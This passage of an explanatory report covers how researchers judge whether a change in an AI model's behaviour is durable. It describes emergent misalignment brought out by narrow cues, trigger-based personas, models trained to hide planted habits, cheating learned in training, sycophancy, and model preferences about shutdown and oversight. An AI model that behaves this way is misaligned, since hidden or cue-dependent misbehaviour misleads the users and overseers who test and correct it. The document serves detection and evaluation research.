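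| Insecure code in the training mix | Model | Misaligned answers, no system prompt | Misaligned answers, coding prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| 20% | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | GPT-4o | Below 0.4% | 25.0% |
| 90% | GPT-4.1 | Below 2.1% | 43.3% |

GPT-4o without the extra training gave no misaligned answers under the coding prompt, so the prompt alone can't explain the result. Training on data with 20% insecure code raised GPT-4o's rate of misaligned answers by about 22 percentage points under the coding prompt and by less than half a point without it. The average rise across the two contexts is about 11 points, and the rise in each context differs from that average by about 11 points, so the version-by-context interaction is as large as the version effect.

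The coding prompt was a narrow cue, but it brought back a broad change of character, with bad answers that extended beyond code. The prompt changed only the format, and the questions were the same ones about wishes, boredom and making money quickly.

The cue can also be a subject. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained models on recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. After training on a set with 20% fish recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the eight ordinary questions. When the questions mentioned the sea, some answers were misaligned:

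- 8.7% when the user was bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip
- 4.3% when the user wanted to make a quick buck in the maritime industry
- 1.4% when the user was choosing historical guests for a seafood dinner party

The model also did as well as the original GPT-4o on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. With 100 answers to each of eight questions, a score of zero suggests a true rate below about 0.4% on those questions. A tester could have asked the same questions another thousand times and made that estimate much more precise without finding the problem.

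### Training the behaviour away

A developer who discovers such a problem can retrain the model on good examples. Dubiński and colleagues started with GPT-4o models trained only on insecure code and trained them further on up to 10,000 harmless conversations. After all 10,000, the models did almost perfectly on the standard test, but with the coding prompt 0.41% of answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate without it.

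That ratio overstates the problem, because 0.41% is only about ten of the 2,400 answers (800 from each of three training runs). The further training removed nearly all of the behaviour that this cue could bring out, so this result is much weaker evidence of a hidden disposition than the mixing experiment.

Further training may work less well when it differs from the situations where the behaviour appears. Dubiński and colleagues cite an Anthropic experiment in which MacDiarmid and colleagues trained models in a way that taught them to cheat on tasks. Safety training on chat-like prompts then removed the resulting misalignment from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the model worked as an agent.

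Surface features of the repair data can also make a repair look better than it is. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained a model on risky financial advice and then on safe advice. About 40 safe examples seemed to repair the model, and it then resisted a second round of risky training. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid improvement disappeared, and they could misalign the repaired model again.

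Inoculation prompting is another approach, meant to prevent the habit from spreading. The developer adds a system prompt during training that makes the bad behaviour seem expected, then leaves the prompt out when people use the model. Dubiński and colleagues tried this with a model trained to answer as Hitler whenever the user asked for a certain format. Without inoculation, the model called itself Hitler in 31% of answers in that format. With inoculation, most training runs produced a model that almost never did so, as long as there was no system prompt.

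The inoculation prompt had told the model to adopt an unexpected character when roleplaying. When Dubiński and colleagues put that instruction back, the model claimed to be Hitler in nearly all its answers. In some runs it also did so under the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters". A tester who didn't know the training data would be unlikely to guess that cue.

Inoculation prompting can still be useful. Anthropic has used it in training Claude, and MacDiarmid and colleagues report that it reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in their setting. Dubiński and colleagues found that cues had weaker effects when the training answers came from the model itself or included its reasoning. Their experiments all used small-scale fine-tuning on examples, so the effects of a company's full training could be larger or smaller.

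### Why a local pattern can be a durable change

The model trained on poisoned recipes gives bad answers only when the conversation mentions the sea, but it will keep doing so until someone trains it again. Its change is both context-specific and lasting, like the code reviewer's terseness in the earlier example.

A tester who sees a behaviour in only one product therefore can't attribute it to that product until they have run the old weights there, as in the chat app example.

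Control models that seem unaffected by training may also show a change only when given the right cue. Betley and colleagues found no apparent effect in their control models, which they trained on insecure code meant for teaching. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the same data and found almost no misalignment on the standard questions, but 7.1% misalignment when they framed the questions as material for a class. GPT-4o, the model used in the original experiment, stayed at 0.3%, so the original result mostly holds for GPT-4o but doesn't carry over to GPT-4.1.

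Ordinary training can produce cues like these by accident. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Chunky Post-Training* that developers assemble post-training data from many separate sets, each with its own format and aim. A model can learn to link a format with a behaviour that nobody intended. Murray and colleagues found such habits in versions of Claude, GPT, Grok and Gemini, including a tendency to reject true facts when a question had a particular form. OpenAI's goblins are another commercial example. That habit was most common under one prompt, but it was in the weights.

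### Persona vectors

Behavioural tests can only detect what their prompts bring out. If researchers can read a model's activations, they can look for a trait more directly. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which are directions in a model's activations that correspond to traits such as sycophancy or malice. Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, built on their method, which works like this for sycophancy:

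1. The researchers write prompts that tell the model to be sycophantic and others that tell it to be the opposite.
2. The model answers the same set of questions under both kinds of prompt. Another model judges the answers, and the researchers keep only coherent ones that show the intended behaviour.
3. They record the activations at one layer of the model while it writes each answer, and average them for each group.
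4. They subtract one average from the other: v = h̄₊ − h̄₋. The result, v, is the persona vector.
5. They add a multiple of v to the activations while the model answers new, neutral questions. If the answers become more sycophantic, v affects the behaviour and doesn't merely accompany it.

To compare two versions of a model, researchers can measure how far the average activations have moved along v:

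shift = (h̄_new − h̄_old) · v / ‖v‖

where ‖v‖ is the length of v. A positive shift means that the new version is further towards the trait.

Persona vectors can help predict the effects of training. According to *Where is the Mind?*, Chen and colleagues showed that their vectors predicted and controlled the personality shifts that narrow fine-tuning produced. *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) similarly reports that training examples that moved a model's activations further along an "evil" vector led to stronger evil behaviour afterwards. Examples written in an evil character moved the activations further than incorrect advice did.

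Context also changes a model's activations, as the work on the Assistant Axis showed for long conversations. A shift in activations between two versions of a model is evidence of changed weights only if both versions process the same text. If each version writes its own answers, some of the shift may come from differences in the text.

A comparison also needs a vector that represents the same trait in both versions. Moskvoretskii and colleagues tested this on OLMo-3, an open model with published copies from many points in its training. They could extract vectors for traits such as evil and sycophancy after only 0.22% of pretraining, and these early vectors still changed the behaviour of the finished assistant. Results were similar for a second model, Apertus. A vector should therefore usually keep working after an ordinary update, although the direction for a trait changes during training.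 The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated.

The same result shows why an "evil" vector in a model is no cause for alarm by itself. A well-behaved assistant has one too, because it learned to write villains in pretraining. A tester needs to find out whether an update has moved the model's ordinary answers along that vector.

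Nadaf tested whether such directions cause emergent misalignment. In an open model with 14 billion weights, Nadaf identified a small group of directions that distinguished a reckless speaker from a careful one across four subjects. After ordinary fine-tuning on harmful data, 27.7% of the model's answers were misaligned. When Nadaf removed those directions from the activations throughout training, the rate was 0.0%, while removing random directions made no difference. Adding the identified directions to the original model, without any training, produced up to 45.4% misaligned answers.

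That is strong evidence that these directions matter in this model. However, removing them also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, so the experiment doesn't show that a developer could keep that behaviour and block only its spread. Nadaf also tried to edit the disposition out of the weights after training, and three different edits failed.

A persona vector may also measure more than the trait it is named after. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) found that using the vectors during training changed models' scores on safety tests, and suggested that the vectors are partly entangled with the tendency to refuse requests. An update that only made a model refuse more often might therefore look like a change in sycophancy.

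### Comparing a model before and after training

Persona vectors require someone to name a trait in advance. Model diffing, the comparison of a model's internals before and after training, can give clues to a change that nobody has thought to test for. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, used this method:

1. They ran the old and new models on the same 10,000 pieces of ordinary text, unrelated to the new training.
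2. At each of the first five tokens, they subtracted the old model's activations from the new model's and averaged the differences over all the texts.
3. They translated each average difference into the words it most strongly suggested.
4. They added the difference, multiplied by a suitable factor, to the new model's activations while it answered everyday requests, which exaggerated whatever the training had added.

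One model developed a preference for cats after training only on lists of numbers. When researchers amplified the difference this training had made and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model's response included a cozy cat coffee.

Minder and colleagues then gave these readings to an AI agent and had it work out what the training had been about. The agent, which could also ask both models up to five questions, identified the general aim for 91% of 33 fine-tuned models. An agent that could ask 50 questions but had no internal readings identified it for 39%.

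The main objection comes from the same study. The traces were strong because every training example shared one theme, so the model could do better on them by always favouring that theme. When Minder and colleagues mixed in an equal amount of ordinary text, no agent could reliably identify the aim of the training. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects and aims at once, left little or no readable trace, and a commercial update is usually more like that than like training on 40,000 documents about cake.

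Later methods cope better with mixed data. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, a team that includes Minder and Dumas, compared the two models' outputs instead of their activations. For every possible next token v after a text x, they calculated

Δ = ℓ_new(v | x) − ℓ_old(v | x)

where ℓ is the raw score that a model turns into a probability. They then listed the tokens that were most often among the 100 largest increases. This beat activation differences at every mixture they tried, including one with twice as much ordinary text as training text.

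They also tried it on a model that other researchers had given 52 strange habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes where it doesn't belong, and had then trained to hide them. The list contained words related to at least a third of the habits, including "chocolate". Some matches are looser, such as "math", and Kocher and colleagues already knew the habits when they looked for matches. The results also depended on the choice of text, as a habit of using color words in Spanish answers showed up when the text was Spanish or multilingual. Researchers who compare the models' outputs therefore still need to vary the context.

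*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) independently compared methods based on weights, activations and outputs, using models with planted hidden behaviours. Each model had a control trained on the same prompts with normal answers. The controls were important because some results that looked like detections also appeared in them, so those results reflected the subject of the training and not the hidden behaviour. No method worked against every attempt to hide a behaviour.

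In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours and gave an investigating agent various tools. Some tools that did well on their own failed to improve the agent's results. The agent's most effective tools used other models to write varied prompts for the model under investigation.

### When weights and behaviour disagree

The simplest internal comparison is to check whether two weight files are identical. If they are, new training can't explain a change in behaviour. If they differ, you can infer almost nothing about character from the difference. For example, Dubiński's control models had new weights after training on secure code, but almost none of their answers were misaligned.

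More detailed internal measurements can mislead in the same way. Earlier researchers saw the direction of a model's weight changes turn suddenly at about the time it became misaligned, and took this as a sign of the transition. Rao and colleagues saw a similar turn during the first round of risky training but not in later rounds, and found that such signs didn't consistently track the model's behaviour.

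A clean result on a behavioural test can be misleading. Schreiber and Goldstein stopped training two large models on insecure code while both still passed a standard test for wider misalignment. They then gave both models adversarial prompts, which try to provoke bad behaviour. DeepSeek-V3.1 did about as well as a version trained on secure code, but Qwen3-235B behaved much like the fully trained, misaligned version.

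| Comparison of old and new versions | What a difference shows | What can remain hidden if there is none |
|---|---|---|
| Weight files | Something in the model changed | Nothing in the weights, though the host may have changed |
| Answers to the same prompts | The weights changed behaviour in those contexts | Behaviour that needs another cue |
| Position along a persona vector, on the same text | The model's processing moved towards or away from that trait | Other traits, and shifts that need another cue |
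| Average activations or token scores on ordinary text | A clue to the subject of the training | Broad or mixed training, or training designed to leave no trace |

The comparisons are most convincing together. Researchers have good evidence that the weights changed the model's character, and of how the change happened, if the new version is more sycophantic on the same prompts, has moved along the sycophancy vector, and returns to its old behaviour when they reverse that movement.

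Reading activations requires the weights of both versions. Anyone who has kept the old files can do this with an open model. Kocher's method requires only token scores, but it requires them for the whole vocabulary. The commercial endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues monitored returned scores for at most 20 tokens. Outsiders can usually compare only the answers of a closed model.

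## How varied the observations must be before a change counts as durable

Thousands of answers from one host, one kind of task and one week can show precisely how a model behaves under those conditions, but it may behave differently under others. Before calling a change durable, a tester has to rule out the host, the context and the date as its cause. That requires testing under varied conditions, and simple statistics can help estimate how many.

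### The generalisability coefficient

A psychologist who gives someone a questionnaire could have chosen different questions, a different day or a different scorer. Generalisability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book, treats the conditions of a test as a sample from all the conditions the tester might have used. The tester can then estimate how much the results would change under a different sample of conditions.

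The method starts from the sum of effects that makes up a score and estimates how much variance each effect contributes. It then sorts these variances into signal and error:

G = signal variance / (signal variance + error variance)

When a tester compares models, the signal is the part of their differences that would remain after averaging over every possible condition. The error is whatever makes those differences vary from one set of conditions to another. An effect that raises every model's score equally cancels out in the comparison, so it is neither signal nor error.

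The generalisability coefficient, G, runs from 0 to 1. The usual minimum is 0.70 for research and 0.80 for decisions about an individual case.

### Five ways of asking about the same preferences

Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, used the coefficient to study what AI models say they prefer. Earlier studies of such preferences had disagreed, but they had used different models, outcomes and instruments, so nobody could tell which difference mattered. Hung gave eight models the same 15 outcomes, including shutdown, repetitive work and the loss of memory between conversations, and changed only the instrument:

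- **Forced choice:** the model picks one of two described outcomes.
- **Numerical ramp:** the model collects points at a stated cost, which rises in numbered steps until the model stops collecting.
- **Verbal ramp:** the steps are the same kind of scale, described in words.
- **Exchange rate:** the model states how much of one outcome it would trade for another.
- **Self-prediction:** the model predicts which of two outcomes it is about to choose.

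Every model was tested on every outcome with every instrument, with five repeats. The instruments have different units, so Hung rescaled each model's scores on each instrument to a common average and spread. This removes differences in overall level but keeps each model's profile, meaning which outcomes it favours more than other models do.

Only five models entered the main analysis, because the other three had too many missing scores. One of the three was Claude Opus 4.8, which refused 18.4% of the scored requests and gave an exchange rate of zero every time it answered an exchange-rate question.

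For the remaining five, the part of a model's profile that stays the same across instruments had a variance of 0.0279. The part that changes with the instrument had a variance of 0.1963, and variation between repeats had a variance of 0.3279. With n instruments and r repeats,

G = 0.0279 / (0.0279 + 0.1963/n + 0.3279/(n × r))

With five instruments and five repeats, the error terms are 0.0393 and 0.0131, and the coefficient G is 0.348. The same formula also gives G for studies that nobody has run.

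| Instruments | Repeats | Scores per outcome | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.051 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 0.348 |
| 5 | 10 | 50 | 0.378 |
| 10 | 5 | 50 | 0.516 |
| 38 | 5 | 190 | 0.80 |

Doubling the repeats and doubling the instruments both take 50 scores per outcome, but doubling the instruments raises G far more. Even unlimited repeats with the same five instruments would raise G only to about 0.42, because repetition doesn't reduce the 0.1963/n term.

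The projection of 38 instruments assumes that the new ones would differ from each other as much as the first five did. Near-copies of existing instruments wouldn't help much. Forced choice and self-prediction ranked the outcomes almost identically (correlation 0.99), and the two ramps gave similar rankings (0.86), but forced choice and the numerical ramp were almost uncorrelated (0.01). The five instruments therefore belong to about three families. A tester who adds 33 rewordings of the forced choice will find plenty of agreement but won't learn whether it extends to the other families.

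Human oversight was the main exception. When Hung analysed each outcome separately, the models' differences over whether to keep or lose human oversight had a coefficient of 0.894, and their differences over accepting criticism had a coefficient of 0.769. Hung found no stable difference between models on four other outcomes, including the deletion of their weights and the ability to leave a distressing conversation. The models may still differ on those outcomes in ways that these instruments can't detect.

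The figures are rough. The highest of 15 estimates is probably high partly by chance, especially with only five models. Gringras's coefficient of 0.251 for safety scores also came from five models and was very uncertain. Hung's general finding that instruments matter is more secure. In Hung's data, 87.6% of the variance that distinguishes one model's profile from another depended on the instrument. In 200 simulated studies with no instrument effect, the figure averaged 27.8% and never exceeded 44.2%.

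Hung also measured differences between models on one day, not changes in one model. Two successive versions of a model may differ less than models from different companies, which would lower the coefficient. But both versions may react to an instrument in the same way, and subtracting one score from the other would cancel that reaction. Nobody can tell from this study which effect is larger.

### Why more tasks don't replace more scaffolds

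Tests of ability have the same limit. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) analysed 29,923 runs from nine AI agent benchmarks, covering 54 models and 13 scaffolds. They asked how reliably each benchmark ranks specific model-scaffold pairs, and how reliably it ranks the models themselves.

The coefficient was between 0.935 and 0.994 for the combinations and between 0.148 and 0.841 for the models. It was lower for the models because a model that does well in one scaffold may do worse in another.

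Adding tasks can't fix this. With unlimited tasks, the coefficient for models approaches

V_model / (V_model + V_interaction / number of scaffolds)

where V_model is the variance between models that persists across scaffolds and V_interaction is the variance in how well particular models suit particular scaffolds. The number of tasks has dropped out of the formula, but the number of scaffolds remains, and each benchmark had only two or three. On Online-Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, unlimited tasks would raise the coefficient from 0.148 to 0.153. The largest possible gain on any of the nine was about 0.10.

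Spreading the same number of tasks over all nine benchmarks instead of one helped much more, raising the projected coefficient from 0.44 to 0.75. The full set of tests cost more than $47,000, but Hardy and colleagues estimate that about 14 tasks from each benchmark would give a coefficient of 0.71 for $8,144.

Graders are another condition to vary. If one language model grades every answer and favours one system's style, adding more questions will not reduce its bias. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) concludes that only adding more graders can reduce this kind of error.

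A company that only wants to know whether its own product has changed can keep its scaffold fixed and spend its budget on tasks, because the coefficients for combinations of model and scaffold are high.

### How many contexts an average change needs

A tester can plan a study of change in the same way, by measuring the difference between two versions in each context. Suppose an update makes an assistant ignore users' worries more often. The tester runs both versions in several unrelated contexts, such as travel planning, tax questions and code review, with enough questions in each that chance hardly affects the result. In this invented example, the behaviour rises by 6 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 8 points between contexts.

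If the tester drew k contexts at random, the 95% interval for the average rise over all such contexts is

6 ± t × 8/√k

The multiplier t is larger when there are few contexts, because the tester then has only a poor estimate of how much contexts vary.

| Contexts | t | 95% interval for the average rise |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.30 | −13.9 to 25.9 points |
| 5 | 2.78 | −3.9 to 15.9 |
| 9 | 2.31 | −0.1 to 12.1 |
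| 10 | 2.26 | 0.3 to 11.7 |
| 16 | 2.13 | 1.7 to 10.3 |

The tester needs at least ten contexts to rule out zero change. Three are too few, however often the tester samples each one, because extra answers don't increase the number of contexts.

Ten contexts is also a minimum, because a different ten would give a somewhat different average and spread. If the true average is 6 and the true spread is 8, only slightly more than half of such samples would produce an interval above zero. A tester would need about 16 contexts for an 80% chance of getting one.

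These numbers depend on how much the behaviour varies. If the standard deviation were 2 points instead of 8, three contexts would be enough. A small pilot study can give a first estimate of this variation.

### How many contexts a consistent pattern needs

A behaviour can become more common on average while becoming less common in some contexts. If the changes in the example follow a normal curve, the behaviour becomes less common in about 23% of contexts. The claim that a model "now does this nearly everywhere" is stronger than the claim that the average rose, and it needs a separate calculation.

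Suppose the tester decides in advance what counts as the pattern appearing, then finds it in all k randomly drawn contexts. If the pattern appeared in only a share p of all contexts, the chance of this result would be pᵏ. To claim with 95% confidence that the pattern appears in at least 80% of contexts, the tester needs 0.8ᵏ to be no more than 0.05. This requires at least 14 contexts, since 0.8¹³ is about 0.055 and 0.8¹⁴ is about 0.044.

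To claim that a pattern appears in at least half of all contexts, a tester needs to find it in 5 out of 5 tested. A claim of at least 90% requires 29 out of 29, while 3 out of 3 supports only a claim of at least 37%. A single exception raises the number needed, so if the pattern is missing from one context, the tester needs 22 contexts in total to support a claim of at least 80%.

Testing in random contexts is a poor way to find habits that appear only after a cue. If a cue occurs in 1% of contexts, a random sample of 14 will miss it 87% of the time, and a tester would need 299 for a 95% chance of including it at least once. Testers can work more efficiently by guessing likely cues from the training data or users' reports and testing those directly.

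If the claim is only that a new version is terse in code review, the tester should draw the 10 or 14 contexts from different kinds of code review, with different programming languages, users and projects. In general, the tester should vary everything that isn't part of the claim.

### 47,000 messages with one user

*Training Stratigraphy* (Claude and Luo, 2026) shows how a very large set of observations can still lack variety. The paper names an instance of Claude as co-author with Zhihan Luo, who had an intimate relationship with the assistant. From October 2025 to May 2026, Luo and Claude exchanged more than 47,000 messages in over 300 sessions, across four main versions of the model.

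Claude and Luo describe five habits that they attribute to training. One is a tendency to follow any statement about the model's own experience with a qualification. Another is to replace sexually direct language with metaphor. They classed a habit as trained if it met at least three of four criteria:

- It recurs in new conversations.
- It persists when the system prompt addresses it.
- It returns under particular conditions.
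- It appears in more than one version of the model.

Their main argument is that they had replaced the default system prompt, so whatever remained must come from the weights. But they replaced it with a custom prompt, which earlier instances of the model wrote and Luo edited, and a searchable archive supplied notes from past conversations. The custom prompt listed self-effacement as a known trained tendency, and naming a habit in a prompt can encourage it.

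A saved note could satisfy their test without any change in the model's weights. If the archive contains "you tend to hedge when you talk about your feelings", a model that reads it may hedge in each new conversation, whenever feelings come up, and in every version that uses the archive. That would meet three of the four criteria.

Some of their observations do fit a trained habit. They report that the habits were strongest at the start of a conversation and weakened as it went on, as one would expect if the conversation gradually outweighed a default. But the effect of a prompt at the start could fade in the same way.

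The two authors are also not independent witnesses. They report that in one session of about 40,000 tokens, the model never substantively disagreed with Luo. They consulted a fresh instance with no system prompt or history, but they gave it a transcript to comment on. This tested whether it would notice the habits in someone else's text. It would have been more useful to test whether it showed them itself.

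With one user and one relationship, k is 1. A tester can't estimate variation between users from a single user, so they can't calculate an interval, however many messages they have. Claude and Luo acknowledge that the sample has one member on each side and call their view "narrow in breadth". Their account is a good source of hypotheses, but a few hundred questions from 14 different users, with the custom prompt and the archive removed, would test them better than another 47,000 messages.

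### Rules from medicine and single-case research

Doctors also have to decide whether behaviour reflects a lasting condition or a reaction to circumstances. CDC's *Diagnosing ADHD* summarises the criteria for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder in DSM-5, the manual that American psychiatrists use. A child must have at least six symptoms of inattention, or at least six of hyperactivity and impulsivity. The summary gives a minimum duration of six months for the inattention symptoms. Several symptoms must occur in two or more settings, such as home and school, and another disorder must not explain them better.

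A child who is restless only at school may be reacting to the school, so it makes sense to require symptoms in more than one setting before diagnosing a broad condition. The same rule would be the wrong test of a durable change in a model, because it would exclude a lasting change limited to one setting, such as terseness that training produced only in code review.

Single-case research is closer to the problem, because it studies one person or one classroom at a time and has no large group to average over. *Single-Case Design Technical Documentation* (Kratochwill, Hitchcock and colleagues, 2010) sets the standard that a researcher must deliberately switch the treatment on and off and attempt to demonstrate its effect at three or more different points in time.

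In the basic design, the researcher measures behaviour in four phases, first without the treatment, then with it, then without it and then with it again. Each phase needs at least five measurements to meet the standard in full. A holiday or a new teacher could coincide with one switch between phases, but such events are unlikely to coincide with all three. If unrelated events are independent and would produce a similar jump 5% of the time, the chance of a jump at all three switches is 1 in 8,000.

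Someone who has both sets of weights can follow this design exactly by running the old version, then the new one, then the old one again, then the new one again, all in the same product.

Outsiders usually can't switch versions, but they may still be able to use a staggered design, which Kratochwill and colleagues recommend for treatments with permanent effects. The researcher introduces the treatment to different cases at different times and checks whether each case changes when its own treatment starts. If three hosts adopt a new version in March, April and May, and the assistant becomes curt on each host just after that host's switch, a fault at one company or an event in one month is a poor explanation.

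The number three is a convention among researchers and, as Kratochwill and colleagues acknowledge, has no formal basis. The What Works Clearinghouse, the US education research service that commissioned the standards, counts three successful demonstrations with no failure as strong evidence, three with at least one failure as moderate evidence, and fewer than three as no evidence.

### No agreed standard for AI models

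There seems to be no agreed standard for how many hosts, contexts or dates a tester must try before calling a change in an AI model durable. Even the narrower task of repeatedly asking models which brands they recommend has no standardised protocol, according to Żatuchin (2026), who proposes one in *The Dice Roll Method*. The paper also mentions a report on the statistics of AI evaluation by NIST, the US standards agency. As Żatuchin describes it, that report recommends methods for handling answers that aren't independent, which is different from setting a threshold for durability.

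Żatuchin's own proposal shows the risk of setting a fixed number of repeats. The first version of the paper reported coefficients of 0.58 for 5 repeats, 0.74 for 10 and 0.81 for 15, and used them to recommend how many repeats to run. Żatuchin later withdrew the recommendations after finding that the figures came from artificial data, which the analysis program had substituted for the real answers.

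In the corrected analysis, the right number depended heavily on what was being compared. For 250 different questions, one or two repeats were enough to reach a coefficient of 0.80. For five versions of one question about gifts, five repeats gave only 0.27, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.52. Differences between brands of car and brands of bank are easy to detect, while differences between wordings are small. Żatuchin now recommends a pilot study, after which the number of repeats for a coefficient of 0.80 is

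4 × (variance between repeats) / (variance between the things compared)

Żatuchin works for a company that sells a product based on the protocol, and all the data come from studies of brand recommendations. But the formula follows from the definition of the coefficient, so it applies more widely. It covers only repeats of the same question, so the tester still has to vary the other conditions.

### A proposed minimum

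The rule below is this report's own synthesis. No standards body has adopted it, and some of its numbers are judgement calls. It applies to one clearly described behaviour and assumes the tester can compare old and new versions of the model on the same prompts, preferably by switching between them at least three times.

| Condition | Minimum | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hosts | Three, run by at least two companies | If only two hosts disagree, the tester can't tell which is unusual |
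| Unrelated contexts | 10 for an average change; 14 without exception for "at least 80% of contexts" | Behaviour varies between contexts |
| Instrument families | Three, including one that records what the model does in a task | Similar instruments share the same bias |
| Dates | Three, spread over at least six weeks | Some faults last for weeks; the lowered reasoning default in Claude Code lasted 34 days |
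| Prompt and memory | One run with both removed and one with the earlier prompt and memory restored | Either could be producing the behaviour |
| Cues | Changes to format, subject, tools, stated date and signs of testing, one at a time | The behaviour may depend on one of them |

If the behaviour appears on only one host or only with a certain prompt, the tester should run the old weights under the same conditions, as in the chat app example.

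Three instrument families are enough for only some behaviours. By Hung's figures, three instruments with five repeats would give a coefficient of 0.83 for attitudes to human oversight but 0.24 for a model's whole profile. A tester who meets this minimum may be able to say that a model has become curter, but not that its whole character has changed.

The number of answers needed is manageable. Three hosts, 14 contexts, three instruments and three dates make 378 combinations, so collecting 20 answers from each of the two versions in every combination gives 15,120. For comparison, Hung made 11,528 requests in 102 minutes. It is harder to build instruments that really differ, wait six weeks and have access to the old version.

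If the old version is no longer available, the tester can use saved answers instead, but only for the prompts and hosts already recorded. The tester can then show that an endpoint's behaviour has changed and that the new behaviour is widespread and persistent. Attributing the change to new weights requires further evidence, such as a staggered release or an announcement from the developer.

Someone who runs public weights on their own computer can attribute a difference to the weights without testing on several hosts or dates. They still need varied contexts and instruments to find out how broad the change is, and they should also vary the date in the prompt.

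### Contexts are never a random sample

Both calculations assume that the tester drew the contexts at random from a known population, but testers rarely do this. They choose tasks that are easy to write and score. Nobody has a list of all the contexts in which people will use a model, and some of those contexts don't exist yet.

Chosen contexts tend to resemble each other, so they are worth less than the same number of random ones. If the results from any two contexts have a correlation of ρ because of this resemblance, k contexts carry as much information about the average as

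k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.3, 14 contexts are worth about three. A tester who writes 14 variations on a customer-service chat may have hardly more evidence than someone who tries three unrelated tasks.

Developers can get closer to a random sample by drawing from logs of real conversations, within their privacy rules. Outsiders can list many kinds of task, user and format, and let a random-number generator choose among them. This stops testers from choosing the cases they expect to work, though the list will still be incomplete. Testers can also leave out each kind of context in turn and check whether the conclusion still holds. Hung left out instruments and models in this way, and the share of profile variance that depended on the instrument stayed between 78% and 93%.

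A better check is to predict what will happen in contexts left out of the analysis. Hardy and colleagues ranked models by ability estimated from nine benchmarks, then compared this ranking with results on four others. The average rank correlation was 0.79, against 0.46 for a ranking by simple average score. Each comparison included only 6 to 20 models, so the individual correlations are uncertain. But a tester who correctly predicts a new version's behavior in five unfamiliar products has evidence that doesn't depend on how the original contexts were chosen.

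The objection therefore limits how exact the numbers can be. "At least 80% of contexts" should mean contexts like those on the tester's list, and 14 is best read as the minimum number of contexts that could support the claim under ideal conditions.

### Severe behaviour cannot wait

If a model starts to encourage suicide or attack real computer networks, a developer should act on one credible case instead of first testing for six weeks to find out whether the weights, a prompt or a server caused it.

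Whether to act depends on the probability of harm, its severity, and the harm the precaution itself would do. If restricting a product for a week does 1 unit of harm and leaving a real problem in place would do 100, the restriction is worthwhile as soon as the probability of a real problem exceeds 1%. At a probability just above 1%, it would still be a mistake to call the problem a durable change.

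Single-case researchers make a similar allowance. Kratochwill and colleagues normally require several measurements in each phase of a study, but they suggest one or two may be enough when the behavior being studied is extreme self-injury. Researchers shouldn't let someone keep hurting themselves to complete a baseline.

Early action should be easy to reverse where possible. A developer can restore the previous version, switch off a tool or add a filter, then undo that step if the cause turns out to be elsewhere. OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users within days of releasing it, without knowing which part of the update was responsible. Retraining is harder to undo, so it should usually wait for better evidence about the cause.

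A developer needs less evidence to act on a risky behaviour than to call it durable, and needs the most evidence to declare the risk over. Before removing a filter, the developer should test the repaired model with the filter off across the full range of hosts, contexts and dates, and search especially hard for cues that might bring the behaviour back.
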